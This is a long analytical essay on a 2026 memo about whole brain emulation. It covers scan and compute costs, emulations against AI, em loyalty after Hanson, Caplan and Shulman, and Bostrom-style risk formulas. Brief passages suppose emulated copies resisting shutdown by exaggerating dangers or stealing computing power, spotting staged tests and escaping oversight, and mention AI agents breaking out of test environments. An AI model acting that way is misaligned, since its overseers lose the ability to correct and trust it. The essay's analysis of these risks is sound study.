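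The author wrote the memo with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. The inputs are therefore worth checking against the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, on which the memo relies. At least one is misreported. The memo describes a four-year scan of a mouse brain by 20 electron microscopes as though it had been done, but Zanichelli and colleagues were calculating how long it would take. The error doesn't affect the arithmetic. Scaling up from the mouse gives 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain, reasonably close to the 300,000 implied by 30,000 microscopes running for ten years.

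The estimate of 20,000 chips for a human brain is uncertain, even though Schons and the memo both reach it. Schons uses the simplest possible model of a neuron. The memo uses a more realistic one, with five compartments per neuron, and reaches the same number by assuming large savings. The biggest comes from updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, rather than 10,000 times a second. Without this, the memo's estimate rises to between 400,000 and a million chips.

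Zanichelli and colleagues agree that the saving could be large, but say most simulation software doesn't support the technique yet and that it helps less in dense, busy networks. The memo's central estimate also assumes that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation.

All these figures depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite an earlier roadmap whose estimates ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Their scenarios leave out hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and all long-term learning, so the emulations couldn't form new memories. The memo doubles the memory for each synapse to try to account for the missing learning, but no one can know how much memory the learning rules need until someone discovers them.

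The emulation's speed is limited by how quickly the chips can complete each step of the simulation. Each step covers 100 microseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish it before any can start the next. At *N* times human speed, a step can therefore take no more than 100/*N* microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each would hold about 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, the 10 microseconds available are too short for the chips to finish the updates.

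Existing brain simulations run much slower than real brains. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. An emulation at five times human speed would have to run more than 300 times faster than this simulation.

Such a limit would undermine Salamon's hope that a four-year lead could give emulated researchers four thousand years to think. At five times human speed, they would get twenty years. That extra time would still be valuable, but a few years' head start in AI research might be just as valuable.

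### The same chips running AI

The memo's author assumes that one running copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s. The 20,000 chips that run a single emulation could therefore run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model.

AI 2027's compute forecast, which the memo uses, projects the equivalent of about 100 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2027. If half of them ran emulations, they could run 2,500. At five times human speed, those emulations would do the work of 12,500 people, about the workforce of one large company. The other half could run between 3.1 million and 6.25 million AI instances. If each instance did as much as one person, AI would do 250 to 500 times as much work as the emulations. Half the world's AI chips is a very generous share for emulations. The memo's author considers even 1% generous, and that would run 50 emulations.

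Counting an AI instance as one person overstates the ability of AI in late 2026, which still fails at much professional work. If an emulation of a good architect or lawyer existed today, it would be worth far more than its speed alone suggests. But emulations would have to compete with whatever AI existed when they arrived, and on the memo's timetable that AI would already match people at most cognitive work.

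Many more emulations could run if human minds need much less computation. In 2020, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the computation needed to do the brain's work. On the memo's assumption that an H100 can manage about 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second on brain simulation, a mind at Carlsmith's estimate would need about eight chips. Fifty million chips would then run 6.25 million such minds at human speed, as many as the highest estimate for AI. At the chip's peak speed, about 10^15 operations per second, each mind would need only one chip.

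| Kind of mind | Chips per mind | Speed | Person-equivalents on 50 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, memo's high cost | 40,000 | 5 | 6,250 |
| Emulation, memo's central cost | 20,000 | 5 | 12,500 |
| Emulation, memo's low cost | 10,000 | 5 | 25,000 |
| Human-like mind at Carlsmith's estimate | 8 | 1 | 6.25 million |
| The same, at peak chip speed | 1 | 1 | 50 million |
| AI instance, current size | 8–16 | 1 | 3.1–6.25 million |
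| AI instance, much larger model | 100 | 1 | 500,000 |

The result depends almost entirely on how many chips each mind needs. If an emulation runs at five times human speed on *c* chips, each chip does 5/*c* of a person's thinking. An AI instance on 8 to 16 chips does between 1/16 and 1/8 of a person's thinking per chip. Emulations therefore match AI per chip when *c* is between 40 and 80, and do a tenth as much when *c* is between 400 and 800. If the memo's central estimate of *c* is twenty times too high, AI still does more than ten times as much work per chip, and the estimate would have to be five hundred times too high for emulations to match AI.

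However, Carlsmith's estimate can't simply replace the memo's, because the two describe different things. He estimated how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. An emulation has to do it the way one particular brain does, which means storing that brain's synapses. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, or about 0.03 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, so a mind running on them might think like a human but couldn't be a synapse-by-synapse copy of one. At the memo's figure of 100 bits per synapse, storing the wiring alone would take more than 26,000 H100s.

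### Ways to make human-like minds cheaper

Distillation, which trains a small neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a large one using far less computing power, might make emulations efficient enough to keep up with AI. Engineers could run a full emulation for a while, record what it does, and train a compact network to do the same. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could replace one region at a time, training each replacement on the detailed activity of the region it replaces. Training would be much slower if they had only the emulation's outward behaviour to use as data.

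The memo's author thinks that engineers could probably distil the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at reasonable cost. Distilling how someone's beliefs and loyalties develop over years is much harder, because the original emulation would have to live through those years to provide the data. At five times human speed and $40,000 an hour, one year of emulated life takes 73 days and costs about $70 million. Ten emulated years take two years and cost about $700 million. An AI company could afford that, especially since it could copy the distilled mind as often as it liked. But two years is a long time if AI is improving quickly, and the process would put an emulated person through years of life to produce training data.

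It would also be hard to know whether distillation had worked. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a system can reproduce a person's behaviour without reproducing its causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer well, but will probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary leaves out. A distilled copy would be trained on far more data, but still from a limited set of situations. People would most want to rely on it in a conflict with powerful AI, which the original emulation might never have faced.

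Better hardware would also make emulations cheaper, though by less than the peak speed of new chips suggests, because memory limits emulations more than calculation does. Peak chip speed has tripled about every two years, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold over the same period. Still, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so going by memory capacity alone, about 5,600 of them could hold what the memo fits on 20,000 H100s. AI would run on the same new chips, so general progress in hardware would do little to help emulations catch up.

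Chips designed to imitate neurons could help emulations more than AI. Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, can model 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these systems to model all the neurons in a human brain, and about 1,300 to model all the synapses. A large data centre could plausibly hold that many, and engineers could improve the design. But demand is lacking. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

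A third way to cut costs is to build a mind with human-like structure and motives without scanning anyone, much as developers train AI now. Such a mind could arrive sooner than an emulation because it would need neither a complete wiring diagram nor a perfect account of how synapses change, and it might need as little computing power as Carlsmith's estimate allows. But it would be a kind of purpose-built AI, and people would face the same difficulty they already have with AI, because they would have to find out by testing whether its motives were really human.

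The memo's author accepts that emulations could become much cheaper but doubts that they could ever compete with AI. A faithful copy of a person's brain inherits its inefficiencies along with the person's personality. Evolution had to build brains from living cells, with slow signals and only the learning methods that chemistry allows, and much of what a brain does has little to do with abstract thought. Engineers designing AI can leave out whatever doesn't help with the task.

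This is a good reason to expect AI to stay ahead, but the capacity premise doesn't require emulations to catch up. A human-like mind on eight chips would cost about $16 an hour, less than a tenth of what a senior knowledge worker costs, and several million of them would add substantially to the human side even if AI could do more. A few thousand faithful copies at $40,000 an hour would add almost nothing to the world's supply of thinking. They would be useful only for jobs where it matters that a particular person does the work, such as supervising AI on behalf of people who already trust them. The cheaper a mind is, the less it can be based on any one person's brain, and the less reason there is to assume it shares that person's loyalties.

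## Whether emulations would use their power for human interests

Even an emulation that perfectly copied someone's loyalties would be loyal only to the people and causes that person cared about. So the allegiance premise, that emulations would use their power for human interests, depends on who counts as human. The word can mean only biological humans, or everyone with a human mind, whether it runs on neurons or chips.

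Counting emulations as human can narrow the power gap with AI without making biological humans safer. Suppose biological humans have 1 unit of power and AI has 30, and emulations then arrive with 9. If emulations count as human, the human side grows from 1 unit to 10, and AI's lead shrinks from thirtyfold to threefold. But biological humans still have only 1 unit, and their share of all power falls from 1/31 to 1/40. Whether the other 9 units protect them depends on what emulations want.

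### Hanson's retirees

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), is the most detailed account of a world shared by biological humans and emulations, or ems. It assumes that ems arrive when other AI is less than halfway to human ability. AI's progress since then makes that assumption doubtful, but the assumption also makes the book useful for examining whether ems would side with biological humans, because no other AI in it matches either group.

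Employers in this world can copy any em, so they copy the most productive ones. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson predicts that most ems will be copies of about a thousand workaholics who are as able as Olympic medallists or heads of state. He calls all the copies of one person a clan.

Copying also drives wages down towards the cost of hardware, because making another em is profitable as long as it would earn more than it costs to run. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of that cost once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs. Talent no longer earns a premium, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a janitor. In an extract on Econlib, he infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today.

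Biological people can't compete at these wages, so they all have to retire. Hanson expects them to live comfortably on investments, because they start out owning the land, shares and patents from which the em economy grows. Their wealth grows fast, even as it becomes a smaller share of the world's total. Ems crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while", as he puts it in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016).

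Hanson compares biological people to today's retirees, whom workers could rob but rarely do. Robbing them would endanger the legal and financial systems that workers also depend on, and many workers have retired parents or friends. Ems would retire too, after perhaps a century of subjective time (time as the mind experiences it), so even unkind ems would have reasons to protect the weak. The comparison holds only if ems and biological people share the same or closely linked institutions and keep many personal ties. Hanson therefore recommends mixing em and human institutions.

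### Caplan's criticisms

Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan reviewed the book harshly on Econlib. One of Caplan's complaints was that Hanson tells readers he is describing the lives of their descendants. Caplan thinks almost everyone would take that to mean biological humans, about whom Hanson writes very little. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that very little happens to biological humans in the em era. In a rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan called this bizarre, since on Hanson's account they become fabulously rich almost overnight.

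Caplan also denied that such rich people would be marginal. If foragers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, he argued, we would say they were ultimately in charge. Hanson answered a similar point from a reader by asking how much control shareholders have over public companies. Owners who live a thousand times more slowly than their managers would have even less control.

Caplan's most serious criticism is that ems might seize biological people's property. Even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of doing so, he puts the chance at around 40% a year, because ems live through millennia in one calendar year. That figure implies about a hundred generations a year, since the chance over *n* generations is 1 − 0.995^*n*. At Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human, with 25 years to a generation, forty generations fit into a year and the chance is 18%. At five times human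 speed, the maximum in the 2026 memo on emulation, a generation takes five calendar years and the annual chance is about 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes a constant risk. The risk might fall if institutions grew sturdier with age, or rise as memories of the human era faded. Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic, but replied that "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last only a year or two. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that in their October 2016 debate Hanson gave a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented underneath that he had meant at most 30%.

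Caplan isn't worried, because he thinks employers would copy the most humble and obedient workers they could find. In another Econlib post (2016), he compares ems to farm animals bred for docility and sees little reason to fear an organised rebellion. He also expects employers to enslave ems and threaten them with pain, as Stalin threatened his nuclear scientists. Hanson thinks extreme docility is unlikely and that threats work mainly for routine physical labour. Caplan replies that the research on motivation covers workers who can quit, and that employers who had tested a few dozen copies would know exactly how much to demand from the rest.

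Neither outcome would establish the allegiance premise. Docile ems, like obedient AI, would add to their owners' power but not necessarily to other biological people's. Terrorised ems would have good reason to turn on biological humans if they got the chance.

### Copies that act as one

Hanson's ems are mostly individuals who trust their clans. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would produce more tightly bound groups called superorganisms, made up of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

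Shulman's argument starts from what employers could gain by deleting emulations. He thinks restarting workers from copies saved at their sharpest might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but the employer would have to delete each copy after use. Trying out teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keeping only the best pupil would mean deleting the rest. Emulations who mainly wanted to go on living would resist being deleted, but members of a superorganism would agree to it.

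Some people might already accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Someone who holds this view might regard being deleted, while a copy saved the night before carries on, as no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, especially if another copy would take over their plans and commitments.

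Competition would then spread this willingness to be deleted. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a lineage that gets slightly more work out of each chip can outbid the others for chips, and emulations who refuse deletion can't afford the hardware they need to run. A government could forbid the practice, but if economies double every few weeks, a country that allowed it might soon be strong enough to disarm its rivals. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless some global authority controlled the competition.

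Such groups would also coordinate far better than ordinary people, who have different interests and can't be sure of each other's. All copies of one saved mind start with the same motives, and a government could test those motives exhaustively before making a billion copies. It could then replace each copy after a short period of work, before its views changed. An army, police force or civil service of such copies would have no internal factions. Shulman notes that it could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or permanent totalitarian rule, with a copy watching each resident if the rulers wished.

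He also suggests that two hostile states could send out joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides, then restore the inspectors from earlier backups so that they remembered no secrets. This would let the states enforce a ban on dangerous technology that neither would otherwise trust the other to obey. In war, however, a superorganism might accept losses that would deter anyone else. If striking first meant destroying the enemy but losing 90% of its own members, it could replace them from saved copies once it had captured enough hardware.

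The balance of power among humans would change drastically. With a thousand clans, only about one living person in eight million would be the source of one. Today a would-be dictator needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. A dictator with one loyal follower and enough computers could replace them with copies of that follower. This could happen even if human minds, taken together, had caught up with AI.

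### Three ways for aims to drift

Resetting copies preserves their aims only if the saved mind had the right aims to begin with and nobody alters it.

Imperfect copying could leave the saved mind with faults from the start. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* suggests that differences in hardware might give emulations different emotions from ours. Regular resets would limit the gradual changes that slightly wrong learning rules could cause, but every copy would share any fault already in the saved file. Testers might easily miss such a fault, since an emulated mother who had lost her affection for her children might still remember exactly how she used to talk about them.

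Deliberate editing could move an emulation's aims further from those of the original person. Shulman expects experimenters to alter emulations in ways that mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the mind impaired or ill, but a few might make it more productive, and experimenters could delete the failures. Hanson thinks brains are too complicated for radical redesign. He expects emulations to keep all the major human capacities but perhaps to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting. Even that could matter, because his comparison with retirees depends partly on family feeling. An editor could also change an emulation's loyalties to suit the file's owner.

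Competition can change a population's aims without changing any individual's. Suppose two lineages start at equal size in an economy that doubles every month, as in Hanson's scenario. One reinvests everything and doubles each month, while the other spends a little on helping biological humans and grows 1.9-fold. After two years, the generous lineage has fallen from half the population to less than a quarter, although none of its members has become less generous. A tax on both lineages would prevent this, but only if some authority could collect it from everyone.

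Competition would also encourage reckless editing. Shulman argues that if falling behind meant being unable to afford hardware, emulations would have to adopt changes that raised their output, even at some risk of insanity or altered values. Over time, he warns, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless. He suggests carefully selecting and testing the first emulations, in the hope that they would form a stable global order before competition changed them much.

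### Human attachments and human power

Emulations would at least start with human attachments. A scanned volunteer already has parents, friends and a country, whereas a developer who wants an AI to care about people has to instil that concern and then check whether it worked. The first scans would destroy the brain, so Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned, unless they were killed against their will, would be those who regarded emulations as human and expected decent treatment. They would probably still see themselves as members of their families.

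Speed would strain these ties. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute phone call with her daughter would feel like about a week. She could slow down for the call, but her colleagues, still running at full speed, would then go about a week without her.

People who care about some people can also be cruel to others. The men who ran the labour camps of Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had human brains, and many had families they loved. Caplan mentions these regimes to show that terror can make people work, but they also support Salamon's point that human values don't stop people from using power against each other.

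Stronger groups don't always rob or destroy weaker ones. Workers could overpower retirees in any rich country, yet they keep paying retirees' pensions. In an online discussion on Overcoming Bias, one participant points out that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers. Another replies that foragers survived mainly in places farmers couldn't easily reach or didn't want. Retirees are safer than foragers were because they share courts, elections and families with the people who could rob them. Human attachments make good treatment possible, but these cases suggest they don't ensure it without shared institutions.

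### What emulations could fairly claim

Even emulations who treated biological people fairly might leave them with much less. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines what digital minds could demand under principles that many people already accept.

One such principle is that welfare payments shouldn't discriminate. Suppose a government can afford $1 trillion a year in basic income, enough to give 100 million citizens $10,000 each. If 9.9 billion emulations qualify too, everyone gets $100. With cheap enough hardware an emulation could live on that, but a biological person couldn't. Allocating money by how much recipients benefit from it would favour emulations even more. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year.

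Equal votes would have a similar effect, because an emulated majority could rewrite tax and property laws. To prevent this, biological people would have to limit emulations' votes or their freedom to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom say that such unequal treatment might be justified for minds very unlike ours, but that this justification doesn't apply to emulations. They discuss the principle that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Emulations' resemblance to humans, which inclines people to trust them, therefore also strengthens their claim to equal treatment.

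Some limits on digital minds might still be fair. Shulman and Bostrom argue that rules people would accept for themselves could apply to digital minds too. If biological people could duplicate themselves, they would presumably stop anyone from winning an election by copying voters, perhaps by making the copies share one vote. They might also require parents to put up money to support their children.

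Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, this is almost as good as giving digital minds everything. They think it might also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because the total would be so large. That depends on growth, since the human share would equal everything people have today only after the total had grown ten thousandfold.

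The hard part would be making the larger party keep the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer such a preference, and worry that in a human it might conflict with deeper desires. A mind designed from scratch might avoid this conflict, but an emulation would be more likely to have it because it has all the desires of the person it came from.

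### A thousand copies of one official

Suppose a country scans its most trusted official, a fifty-year-old who has run the national audit office honestly for twenty years. A thousand copies of her then check the work of powerful AI systems for a century of subjective time.

| Subjective time since the scan | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed | Calendar time at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
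| 1 year | 9 hours | 73 days |
| 10 years | 4 days | 2 years |
| 50 years | 18 days | 10 years |
| 100 years | 37 days | 20 years |

Copying emulations makes them more likely to betray the public together, even before their aims drift. If a thousand different officials each had a 1% chance of betraying the public, about ten would do so, and the other 990 could catch them. If the thousand were instead copies who all responded in the same way to the same bribe or argument, there would be a 1% chance that all of them betrayed the public, and otherwise none would.

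After fifty subjective years, half of what each copy remembers happened after the scan, and most of her friends are other versions of herself. At the higher speed, less than three weeks have passed for the citizens she serves. She may be as honest as ever, but she knows the public about as well as someone who emigrated half a lifetime ago.

Her interests may diverge from theirs much sooner. Suppose parliament decides in her first year to save money by shutting down half the copies. The copies still have the values they had on the day of the scan, but they now have a reason to resist that the original official never had. They might exaggerate the dangers of AI to protect their budget, or even steal computing power.

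If *E* is the copies' power and *p* is the chance that they side with the citizens in a given conflict, they add *E*(2*p* − 1) to the citizens' side on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. If a hostile AI wanted the chips the copies run on, *p* might be close to 1 even after a century. In the dispute over shutting the copies down, it might fall below one half within a year. The citizens could therefore be right to count the copies as allies against AI and as opponents in the budget dispute.

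Shulman's resets would help, because copies restarted from the original scan after every subjective week would never have more than a week to diverge from the official whom people trusted. At the higher speed her outlook wouldn't go out of date, because only 37 days would pass outside. But the country would end about 5.2 million short lives over the century, and she would have to sincerely accept that. The citizens would also have to trust whoever kept the scan.

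People could also test emulations by staging temptations in simulations. Hanson expects emulations to be especially loyal in unusual situations because they would suspect a test. This works only while someone else controls the computers, since emulations that ran the computers themselves could find out whether a situation was real.

Once the citizens can no longer test or replace the copies, they should stop assuming the copies will side with them in any conflict where the copies stand to lose. That point would come on the first day if the country had put the copies in charge of their own computers, but it might not come within the century if the copies were regularly reset and their computers were independently controlled.

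## Whether it is safer for emulations to come before AI

Even loyal emulations would probably protect people only for a while, because someone would later build AI that outmatched emulations too. People would have faced two upheavals instead of one. Having emulations first is safer only if they reduce the danger from AI by more than the danger they add.

### Two transitions instead of one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the risk of a "second transition" if emulations come before AI. A transition is a period in which a new kind of mind becomes able to outmatch those who held power before it. Even if people handled the arrival of emulations safely, Bostrom writes, they would still have to get through the arrival of AI, which he considers the more powerful form of machine intelligence in the long run. If AI came first, there would be only one dangerous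 transition, because any emulations built later could hardly overpower a civilisation that already had stronger AI under control.

Bostrom also doubts that the arrival of emulations would be as safe as it looks. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists three supposed advantages of emulations over AI, with his reservations about each:

- People understand how human minds behave. But they know much less about how modified ones would behave, and engineers could design AI to be easy to understand.
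- Emulations would inherit human values. But an emulation might be accurate enough to do a job without being accurate enough to keep the original's values, and those values might not be very good.
- Emulations might take longer to pull far ahead of humans. Bostrom sees no clear reason to expect this, although emulations use computers less efficiently than AI could, and might surpass people only in speed and numbers.

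A slower change would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom thinks would be bad.

The second transition might be easier than the first. AI would overtake minds that were already fast and numerous, so its lead would grow more slowly. Its overseers would also be closer to it in ability, which should make it easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead and so have time to develop AI without pressure from rivals. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk from both is unclear.

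### Adding up the risks

Let *e* be the chance that the emulation transition ends in catastrophe. Let *a′* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe afterwards, given that the emulation transition went well, and let *a* be the chance that AI causes one if it comes first. With emulation first, people avoid catastrophe only by getting through both transitions, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)(1 − *a′*). Emulation first is therefore safer only if

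*e* + *a′* − *e*·*a′* < *a*, or equivalently *a′* < (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

If *a* is 20% and *e* is 10%, *a′* has to be below about 11%, so emulations would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half to offset the risk they add. These numbers, like the others in this table, are illustrative.

| Risk from AI alone (*a*) | Risk from emulations (*e*) | *a′* must be below | Required cut in AI risk |
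|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | 44% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% | 71% |
| 50% | 10% | 44.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 33% |

Emulations need to remove a smaller share of the AI risk when that risk is higher to begin with. With *e* at 10%, they must remove 44% of an initial AI risk of 20%, but only 11% of an initial risk of 50%. This helps explain why, according to *Superintelligence 27*, promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about humans solving the control problem (making sure that very capable AI is safe and beneficial).

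Hurrying emulations also makes more sense for people who expect them to arrive at about the same time as AI, since a small push could then change the order. Someone confident that emulations will come first anyway has less reason to hurry them. Bostrom points out that doing so could even be counterproductive, because there would be more time to work on the control problem if superintelligence arrived later.

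The formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad and leaves out any outcome short of catastrophe. Someone who counts a permanent dictatorship run by copies of one person as a catastrophe should use a higher *e* than someone who counts only extinction.

### What emulations would do to the risk from AI

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AI could become more powerful than emulations and that the second transition would probably be the more dangerous one. He replies to Bostrom that emulations would manage that transition better than biological humans. He argues that if a team of fast, highly competent emulated researchers couldn't build safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed.

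The public would probably want to copy unusually ethical people, at least while the technology was new. Eth concedes that market forces might later matter more, and that employers would choose emulations for profit. But he notes that the workers in Hanson's em economy would be more patient and rational than most people today, and would make fewer mistakes. There is weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better at preparing for disasters. However, fiercer competition might lead companies to treat safeguards as optional.

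Emulations could also help with the technical work of making AI safe. Some proposals have AI learn human values by watching people and receiving their feedback, and emulations could supply far more feedback in a given time. Another proposal connects AI directly to human brains so that it carries out the human's wishes. Eth points out that a virtual brain would be easier to connect than a biological one and might be fast enough to keep up with the AI.

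Much of this depends on speed. Suppose an AI system takes 30 days to go from harmless to dangerous. Overseers running at a thousand times human speed, the figure Eth takes from Hanson, would have about 82 years of thinking time to notice and respond. At five times human speed, the limit in the 2026 memo on emulation, they would have five months, while an AI running at fifty times human speed would have about four years. Those overseers would still have more time than biological humans, who would have only the 30 days, but they would be slower than the AI they were watching.

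GMcGowan's *Digital people could make AI safer* adds three reasons to expect a lower *a′*. One is that digital people would be cheaper to consult than biological people, so developers could afford to have a human mind check more of what an AI does. At the memo's prices, this is wrong for faithful emulations, because an hour of emulated thought would cost at least forty times as much as an hour of a senior professional's time. It could be right for much cheaper human-like minds, if people could trust them as reviewers.

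GMcGowan also expects less demand for AI, because digital people could do many of the same jobs, and assumes that slower AI development would be safer. But GMcGowan acknowledges that a world with many digital people would grow much faster. If AI development took 4% of the economy's output and digital people reduced that to 2%, spending on AI would return to its old level once the economy had doubled. In Hanson's scenario, that takes about a month. Employers would also still want AI for work that digital people couldn't or shouldn't do, since digital people need breaks and deserve decent treatment.

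The third reason is that societies with digital people would police their computers better. They would have to deal with criminals and spies who could think very fast and copy themselves, and digital people would want inspectors to check that nobody was enslaving minds on private servers. Those protections would also make it harder for hostile AI to steal computing power or hide. Emulations would improve security less now than they would have in 2022, because AI agents that break out of test environments have already given companies and governments a strong motive to secure their computers.

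Emulation might bring extra computers and better AI algorithms, which would raise *a′* instead. Social upheaval would also raise it, if governments were still settling digital people's votes, wages and property when AI overtook them. As a partial remedy, Salamon suggests designing institutions for emulations in advance, since people already know roughly what such minds would be like.

### What would make the arrival of emulations dangerous

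Eth thinks *e* would be fairly low. None of the billions of human-level minds already in the world has taken it over, so a few more are unlikely to do so immediately. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Brains also tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors should be less dangerous than errors in AI. This tolerance may protect against errors that would make an emulation break down, but it is less reassuring about errors that would slowly change its loyalties.

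In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary research happens. They think emulation would generally be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the world's computers could run only a hundred emulations at first, people would have time to adapt as the number grew. If emulation arrived when computers could run a hundred million, the population might jump almost overnight.

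The stock of chips is growing because of AI, whether or not anyone works on emulation. Half the stock could run 2,500 emulations at the end of 2027. If the stock doubled every two years after that, half of it could run about 2.5 million by the end of 2047, around the most optimistic date for a human emulation. This is a reason to prefer an early emulation transition, but it conflicts with Bostrom's reason for wanting superintelligence later. An earlier transition might reduce *e* but leave less time to reduce *a′*.

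Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations could then start at once. A larger first group would presumably include more different people, making it harder for one person's copies to dominate. But scanning early could also leave people with less warning. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes Bostrom's argument that the amount of warning depends on the order in which scanning, hardware and brain modelling mature. If modelling came last, thousands of scans might already be stored and a single discovery could start them all running, whereas if scanning came last, outsiders could see someone building warehouses full of microscopes.

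*Superintelligence 27* questions whether an emulation transition would be slower than an AI transition, because emulation might advance unusually abruptly. A small final improvement in accuracy could turn an emulation that is useless as a worker into one that can do almost any job.

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the safety of emulation also depends heavily on whether owners can enforce their rights over computing time. If they can, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. For example, a government could break into a rival's data centre and gain a workforce of copied scientists in a day.

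Computer security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. If the computers that run emulations can be made secure, Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make the technology safer, and they tentatively favour open research and free software. If insecurity is unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. The attacks by OpenAI's models in July 2026 are some evidence that it is unavoidable, although OpenAI has since used AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in its own defences.

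The amount of hardware an emulation needs affects *e* and *a′* in opposite directions. An emulation that needed 20,000 chips working in step would find it very hard to hide on stolen computers, but there would be too few such emulations to oversee much AI. Emulations that needed only eight chips each could oversee a great deal of AI, but they could also escape, multiply and fight over hardware much more easily. A forecast therefore shouldn't combine the low *e* of emulations that need many chips with the low *a′* of emulations that need few.

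### Whether to speed up emulation research

Even if it were safer for emulations to come before AI, trying to bring that about could increase the risk, because the research might instead produce neuromorphic AI. Such AI borrows some features of the brain's organisation without reproducing any brain accurately. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before even a crude, distorted emulation.

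Bostrom and Eth both regard neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of the three kinds. It would be messier than AI designed from first principles, which would make it harder to give chosen values, and it would lack the compassion and other safeguards of a real human brain. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that first falls as AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it approaches a faithful copy of a person. A project that tries to make such a copy but stops partway could therefore produce AI that is close to the least safe point on the curve.

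Critics of the research expect this to happen, because AI developers could use partial results such as an account of how neurons learn. One reader of GMcGowan's post suggested keeping the research secret. A very large project would then have to avoid leaks for many years and stay funded without publishing its results.

Eth's answer is to pursue research that makes emulation more likely to come first without making neuromorphic AI more likely to do so. Neuromorphic AI requires a conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation requires more knowledge of its details. He therefore favours work on nanoscale probes that could record what happens inside the synapses of a living brain, and argues that emulation is unlikely without them. But he also says that such probes would greatly benefit neuroscience in general, which is one of the two main ingredients of neuromorphic AI, so it isn't clear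 that they would meet his condition.

The risk formula shows how demanding such a condition is. Let *R* be the total risk with emulation first. If a research programme raises the chance of that order from zero to *p*, but raises the risk from AI by *δ* whenever AI still comes first, it reduces overall risk only if

*p*(*a* − *R*) > (1 − *p*)*δ*.

If *a* is 20%, *e* is 10% and *a′* is 5%, then *R* is 14.5% and emulation first is clearly better. If the programme gives emulation a 5% chance of coming first, it does more harm than good once *δ* exceeds about 0.3 percentage points. With a 50% chance, the threshold is 5.5 points.

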